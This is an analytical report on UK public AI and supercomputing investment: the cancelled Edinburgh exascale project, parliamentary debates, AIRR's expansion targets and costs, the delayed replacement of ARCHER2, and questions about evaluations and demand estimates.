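The university had spent the £31 million on a new wing of its Advanced Computing Facility, built for the exascale machine. The wing was part of the Edinburgh and South East Scotland City Region Deal, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*. City region deals combine money from the UK and Scottish governments with local contributions, so some of the £31 million may have been public money.

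Planning had gone on for much longer than the building work. Parsons (2025), the director of EPCC, gave a timeline of the project in *National Supercomputing*. A working group finished the first draft of a business case in August 2019. UKRI began its formal approvals in March 2023, and a grant application went in that October. By 2024 the design had 6,000 nodes, the separate computers that make up such a machine, and 24,000 GPUs. Kyle's description of the project as "uncosted" is hard to accept, because a team would not normally get so far without estimating the price. But the government had still not approved the business case, as Clark confirmed to Parliament on 25 July 2024, about a week before the cancellation became public, when a member asked for the project's timetable.

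The delay did have one advantage. By May 2025, Parsons expected newer chips to reach one exaflop with 8,000 to 12,000 GPUs, at most half the number in the 2024 design, although the machine would have less memory. He still called the project's timeline "far too long" and wanted the country to aim for at least two exaflops rather than one.

### The Lords debate of 21 November 2024

Peers returned to the cancellation sixteen days after Kyle's evidence, in a debate on the Communications and Digital Committee's report on large language models. Four Conservatives and the crossbencher Baroness Wheatcroft regretted it. Baroness Stowell said it sent "the wrong message about the UK's ambition" and compared Britain with France, which she said had spent 60 per cent more on AI since 2018. Lord Ranger reported the industry's disappointment and asked how ministers would make up for the lost computing power.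 Lord Kamall asked where the country now stood on compute.

Wheatcroft made the most practical suggestion. She noted that the chancellor had just changed the fiscal rules to allow more borrowing for investment, and asked whether compute would qualify. She also described the Edinburgh machine as fifty times more powerful than the existing "AI resource", but the comparison should have been with ARCHER2.

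Viscount Camrose had been AI minister in the government that promised the money, but he did not say that it had existed. He asked the science minister, Lord Vallance, to respond without repeating the arguments about the "black hole", the gap that Labour said it had found in the public finances.

According to Hansard, Vallance did as he was asked and did not say whether the money had existed. He told peers that the Bristol and Cambridge machines would be fully operational in 2025 and would raise the country's capacity thirtyfold. He said the Action Plan would set out what more was needed, and the government would take that forward in its multi-year spending review. He also warned peers not to "conflate exascale with AI compute", because AI compute mattered most to the subject of the debate.

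He was right about the difference between the machines, but his answer on the cancellation was weak. The Conservatives had announced the thirtyfold increase in November 2023, with the £300 million that survived. If AI compute was what mattered, the obvious loss was the £500 million for AIRR, which none of the five critics had mentioned. In her closing speech, Stowell accepted the distinction but still thought that cancelling a commitment to compute sent a "confusing and mixed message", since people took such commitments as a sign of the country's ambition.

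### What ministers left unanswered

Labour's written answers were not much more informative than the Conservatives' had been. In September 2024 a peer asked how Britain would stay competitive after the cuts to AI investment, and Vallance cited the thirtyfold increase and the Action Plan. When an MP asked whether DSIT had estimated the costs and benefits of the Edinburgh machine, Clark said that future investment decisions would follow a long-term plan, but did not say whether an estimate existed. Another MP asked whether Kyle had talked to the university since the cancellation. According to the reply on Parallel Parliament, he and his department "regularly engage" with many organisations, including Edinburgh.

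In March 2025 a peer asked directly about plans for exascale computing, and Vallance began his answer with AIRR (Parallel Parliament, *ICT*, 2025). Four months earlier, he had warned the Lords against confusing the two. By July he could cite the Next National Supercomputer.

No minister of either party has told Parliament how the £800 million would have been divided between financial years, or how much of it, if any, was in DSIT's plans for 2024–25. Ministers have also not said whether DSIT asked the Treasury for the money before dropping the project, or whether it asked again before the October Budget. A committee could probably answer most of these questions by asking for the business case and the Treasury's letter setting DSIT's budget for that year.

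## Is the promised expansion being delivered?

Since January 2025 ministers have promised more money for public compute than they dropped in 2024. Most of the promised computing power should arrive at the very end of the decade. By early December 2026 AIRR had grown by only about a quarter since its launch. The new Edinburgh machine has its budget, but it will open more than a year after the closing date of the machine it replaces.

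### The promises and the money

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aimed to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Under the UK government's Compute Roadmap, published that July, AIRR would grow from 21 AI exaflops to 420 at a cost of over £1 billion, and Edinburgh would get up to £750 million. That leaves up to about £250 million of the "up to £2 billion" total, presumably for the smaller machines, software and training that the Roadmap also covers. Annual spending on AIRR starts low and should pass £300 million in 2029.

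Under the Roadmap, the government would also buy time on commercial clouds, look for private partners to build and perhaps run new machines, and give users a single portal. The portal is now in use. The cloud part seems to have started, since govdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages, recorded a new "cloud access call" on AIRR's page on 17 July 2026.

On 8 June 2026 DSIT published its *UK AI Hardware Plan*. The largest item is a £750 million supercomputer that mixes several kinds of chip and is due to join AIRR and go live in 2030. Hazell (2026), who works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, distinguishes it from Edinburgh's £750 million machine in *UK Sovereign AI*. It is unclear whether the money for the new machine comes on top of the "over £1 billion" for AIRR. Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, described the mixed-chip system to MPs that week as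 part of the £1 billion, which suggests that most of the money already promised will go on this one machine.

| Promise | Money | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Dawn six times as powerful | £36 million | Spring 2026 | Zenith launched in June; on offer to applicants since October |
| Mixed-chip supercomputer for AIRR | £750 million | 2030 | Announced |
| AIRR at 420 AI exaflops | Over £1 billion | 2030 | About 27 |
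| Next National Supercomputer, Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | 2027 | Building work under way |

### What "twenty times" means

Ministers have used several multiples to describe AIRR's growth, each with a different starting point. In March 2025 Lord Vallance said that the first two machines would raise public compute capacity thirtyfold and that AIRR would then grow "a further 20x", according to Parallel Parliament. A UK government infographic from January 2026 puts the first increase at tenfold, from 2 exaflops to 21. The 420-exaflop figure is therefore a better test of delivery than any of the multiples.

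The chip counts for both machines in Narayan's April 2026 answer on capacity were unchanged since July 2025, so AIRR had not grown in its first nine months. Isambard-AI's 21.6 AI exaflops account for the Roadmap's starting figure, which therefore seems to leave out Dawn. An unofficial website, *UK public-sector AI compute*, adds one AI exaflop for Dawn. The target of 420 AI exaflops would take about 106,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, but the government should need far fewer because newer chips are faster.

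Zenith is the only new AIRR supercomputer so far. Baroness Lloyd, who answered for DSIT in the Lords, told peers in February that £36 million would "expand" Dawn sixfold by spring. But Zenith replaced Dawn, as Cambridge University Hospitals noted, so their capacities cannot be added together. If Dawn supplied one AI exaflop and Zenith supplies six, AIRR now has about 27 AI exaflops, or 6 per cent of the target.

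At Isambard-AI's price per AI exaflop, the rest of the expansion would cost far more than ministers have promised:

- Isambard-AI: £225 million ÷ 21.6 ≈ £10.4 million per AI exaflop
- still to come: 420 − 27 = 393 AI exaflops
- cost at that price: 393 × £10.4 million ≈ £4.1 billion

To deliver the promised expansion for about £1 billion, the government needs the price of compute to fall by three-quarters, which is possible by 2030. Zenith seems to have cost about £6 million per AI exaflop, although it went to a university that already had a supercomputing centre, and its makers may have contributed to the cost.

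Officials could also report 420 AI exaflops with roughly half the hardware by counting 4-bit calculations instead of 8-bit ones, because newer chips do 4-bit calculations about twice as fast. The Roadmap does not specify which precision it counts, though its starting figure of 21 is correct only for 8-bit calculations. A committee checking progress should ask which precision the department is using.

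### Why ARCHER2's replacement is late

The National Audit Office concluded in March 2026 that DSIT and UKRI "were too slow to replace ageing supercomputers". Its findings on computing concern ARCHER2 and its successor, so AIRR's expansion has not had the same audit.

ARCHER2 ranked 22nd in the world when it opened in November 2021. By the time of the report it had fallen to 88th and was nearing the end of the usual five-year life. The auditors traced the delay to a proposal for an exascale machine that UKRI and the then business department commissioned but did not approve. Government reviews in 2021 and 2023 then asked ministers to publish a plan for replacing the country's systems, which they did in July 2025. In the meantime, DSIT and UKRI had developed the Edinburgh exascale project, which the new government cancelled because of what the auditors called "short-term affordability challenges".

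ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, and UKRI expects to switch on its replacement 13 months later, in December 2027. Researchers will not get access until early 2028. If the service begins that spring, as Scottish Business News expects, they will have gone at least 16 months without a national machine of this kind.

Even December 2027 is possible only because the University of Edinburgh had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection at the site. A new connection can take several years. Grid constraints are among the subjects of the Lords inquiry that opened in November, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

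The £750 million is about ten times what ARCHER2 costs to build and maintain, partly because the new machine could use up to eight times as much electricity. Unlike the £800 million of 2023, this money is in a budget. The auditors wrote that DSIT had "allocated" it to cover construction, five years of operation and a contingency. Five years from December 2027 ends in late 2032, but UKRI's budget settlement runs only to March 2030. The auditors found only two DSIT programmes with budgets beyond that date, which Mian told MPs were the quantum computing centre and a molecular biology laboratory. Unless UKRI pays in advance, almost three years of Edinburgh's running costs may depend on the next spending review.

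ARCHER2 opened 18 months late because its advanced hardware and new software needed much more testing than expected. A system that combines several kinds of chip, some from young companies, could easily have the same trouble. A similar delay to the 2030 machine would push most of AIRR's expansion into 2031 or later.

### The hearing of 11 June 2026

MPs put these findings to officials in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the chair, asked why the department had ignored repeated warnings that Britain was falling behind. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, replied that UKRI had seen the need in good time and written a business case, but there "just was not enough fiscal headroom".

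This fits Kyle's account of 2024 and may well explain why nobody bought a machine, but not why there was no plan, since publishing a timetable for replacing old computers costs very little. No member asked why the timetable had taken four years. Chapman had been in his post for only ten months. Alexandra Jones, a DSIT director general since June 2023, was better placed to answer, but she spoke only about the Met Office's supercomputer and British researchers' access to European machines.

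UKRI had told the auditors it could reduce the gap's effect on researchers. Chapman went further, telling MPs that there "should be no gap for the users" because smaller machines around the country would together offer more compute from November than ARCHER2 did. One of them, Mary Coombs at the Hartree Centre in Cheshire, runs at 24.4 petaflops against ARCHER2's 19.5, so his claim about total capacity is believable.

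Capacity is only part of the problem. ARCHER2 uses conventional processors, and researchers may have to rewrite its programs before they run well on GPUs. They also cannot easily split one very large simulation between machines in different cities. The committee did not ask how much of ARCHER2's work could move to other machines.

Expectations of the Edinburgh machine have also fallen. Ministers projected in the Roadmap that its capacity would put it among the top five supercomputers "of today", meaning July 2025. The auditors expected it to reach exascale only "in the best-case scenario". Chapman told MPs it would be in the top 50, and said he could not be more exact until UKRI had bought the hardware. These statements can all be true, since the fifth-fastest machine in mid-2025 ran at a little over half an exaflop and the rankings will have changed by 2028. But the fiftyfold improvement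 on ARCHER2 depends on reaching the full exaflop. UKRI's decision in July to abandon open procurement for a national supercomputer contract will probably make it harder for Parliament to follow the purchase.

When asked how UKRI measures results, Mian raised the plan for British chips. He said that in the past the department would have bought whichever chips performed best, probably from one or two American companies. It now wants an AIRR system that can use different kinds of chips, so that a British chip company can win its first large customer and then sell to others. Clifton-Brown "hugely" welcomed this.

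The members did not ask how buying British chips might disadvantage AIRR's users. According to Hazell, £400 million of the £750 million is for specialised chips, including £150 million for an advance market commitment, a promise to buy chips that run finished AI models if they meet a set standard. Taxpayers pay nothing for chips that fail the standard, but the timetable could still slip. If the British chips are late or hard to program, officials will have to choose between helping the companies that make them and reaching 420 AI exaflops, and they have not said which comes first.

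The committee does not appear to have published a report on this inquiry by early December 2026, so there is no government reply either. UKRI wrote to the committee on 25 June. According to a summary, the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from UK Research and Innovation* (2026) covers research posts in physics and spending by region. Members had asked for more information on those two subjects, but not on supercomputers.

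### Who gets the time, and on what conditions

In the Roadmap, ministers promised "big bets over small wins" and said they would not spread capacity thinly. They did not give the size of the shares reserved for the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute, so universities cannot tell how much of an expanded AIRR will be open to them.

At the June hearing, Clifton-Brown asked who decides what users pay. (He wrongly called ARCHER2 a "quantum computer", and no witness corrected him.) Chapman said that start-ups pay almost nothing and that a panel, rather than one person, chooses between applications based on excellence, novelty and impact. The description of a panel can't apply to AIRR's Gateway route, which uses a single reviewer and a partial lottery, so Chapman may have been referring to larger awards.

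A peer asked in April 2026 which contract terms, monitoring and audits stop people using AIRR to train models in breach of copyright. Lloyd replied that every user signs an access agreement with the host university and the funder, and that training on copyright works in the UK needs a licence unless an exception applies. If there is evidence or reasonable suspicion of a breach, the university can investigate, suspend or end the user's access, and take back computing time.

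These are serious penalties, particularly for a start-up halfway through training a model. But Lloyd's answer is weak on enforcement. She described no monitoring or audit, though half of the question was about that. A university would therefore have to learn of a breach from someone else, and a copyright owner usually can't see what a company has trained on. She also did not say whether the agreements mention copyright or whether any user had lost access.

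### What the first evaluation found

In November 2026 BIST published an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics of AIRR's set-up and first months. According to Salmon, the consultants called the speed of delivery "remarkable" by the standards of government projects. Most of the users they surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. About two-fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

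The 414 projects at 43 universities support ministers' claim that AIRR reaches researchers widely. But the number of projects is a poor measure of how much AIRR has done, because a project can use a few hundred GPU hours or more than a million. Other counts are also very different. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* gives around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users for Isambard-AI's first year alone, though the periods and definitions probably differ. GPU hours by type of user would be much more informative.

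London Economics found that capacity had been sufficient during the period it studied, but that demand was already starting to look "constrained by system capacity" as the Sovereign AI Unit gave out more computing time. In the more recent *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, Olson (2026) reports that Isambard-AI is more than 90 per cent busy and that some applicants have asked for ten times the available time. About three-quarters of its time goes to academic research and most of the rest to smaller companies. Olson's main source is the centre that runs the machine, which wants money for a larger one next door, but London Economics' evaluation supports the general picture.

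Olson also cites a May 2026 survey in which 87 per cent of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without free access. This is the best figure AIRR's supporters have, but it is weak evidence. Users who got something valuable for free have good reason to say they needed it. Some might have rented a smaller amount of cloud time or found another grant, and a survey can't show what they would have done. The survey also leaves out people who applied and failed, and those who never applied because they couldn't meet the conditions or had no one to adapt their software.

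UKRI could get much better evidence from its lottery. Applicants who miss out by chance should be similar to those who win, so comparing what the two groups have produced a year or two later would give a fair estimate of what the free computing time added. UKRI would need to analyse first-time users separately, because they get priority in the draw, and track both groups equally carefully.

A companion report puts the return on public AI compute at £6 for every £1 spent. There is reason for caution here too, because the auditors noted that the benefits of research infrastructure are particularly hard to value in money and that UKRI does not rely mainly on such ratios when choosing projects.

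### A demand figure too large to use

Technopolis's total for Britain's current demand, 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, counts hours on one particular chip, Nvidia's H100. According to Salmon, the study predicts 1.1 trillion by 2031. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so it is easy to work out how many chips the current figure implies:

- 33 billion ÷ 8,760 ≈ 3.8 million chips
- 40 billion ÷ 8,760 ≈ 4.6 million chips

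*UK public-sector AI compute* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the large American AI data centres it tracks have computing power equivalent to 4.1 million H100 chips. Britain uses less AI compute than all of those data centres combined.

Four million H100s would also need more power than all the UK's data centres have available. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need about 2.8 gigawatts before cooling. The UK government's Roadmap described 6 gigawatts as three times the data centre capacity available in the country, which implies a total of about 2 gigawatts, including the many sites that do no AI work.

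Some of the demand could be for computing abroad, but hardly enough to close the gap. Writing "billion" for "million", either in the study or in the account of it, wouldn't explain the gap either, because Isambard-AI at 90 per cent use supplies about 43 million GPU hours a year, more than the whole country's demand would then be. The most likely explanation is that the consultants scaled up a small number of survey answers too far. Mistakes of this size do happen. Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, reported that in April 2026 the government raised the Roadmap's forecast of carbon emissions from AI about a hundredfold.

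The predicted growth, roughly thirtyfold by 2031, depends on who answered the questionnaire, though not on the units. The questionnaire behind the study, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked users about their current computing and how fast they expected it to grow. techUK's *Call for input* invited responses from anyone who used advanced compute or expected to. People who want more computing time are the most likely to spend 20 minutes on such a form, and they know that a high answer may help them get it. Until BIST explains the totals, the queues for AIRR's machines are a better guide to how much more capacity it needs.
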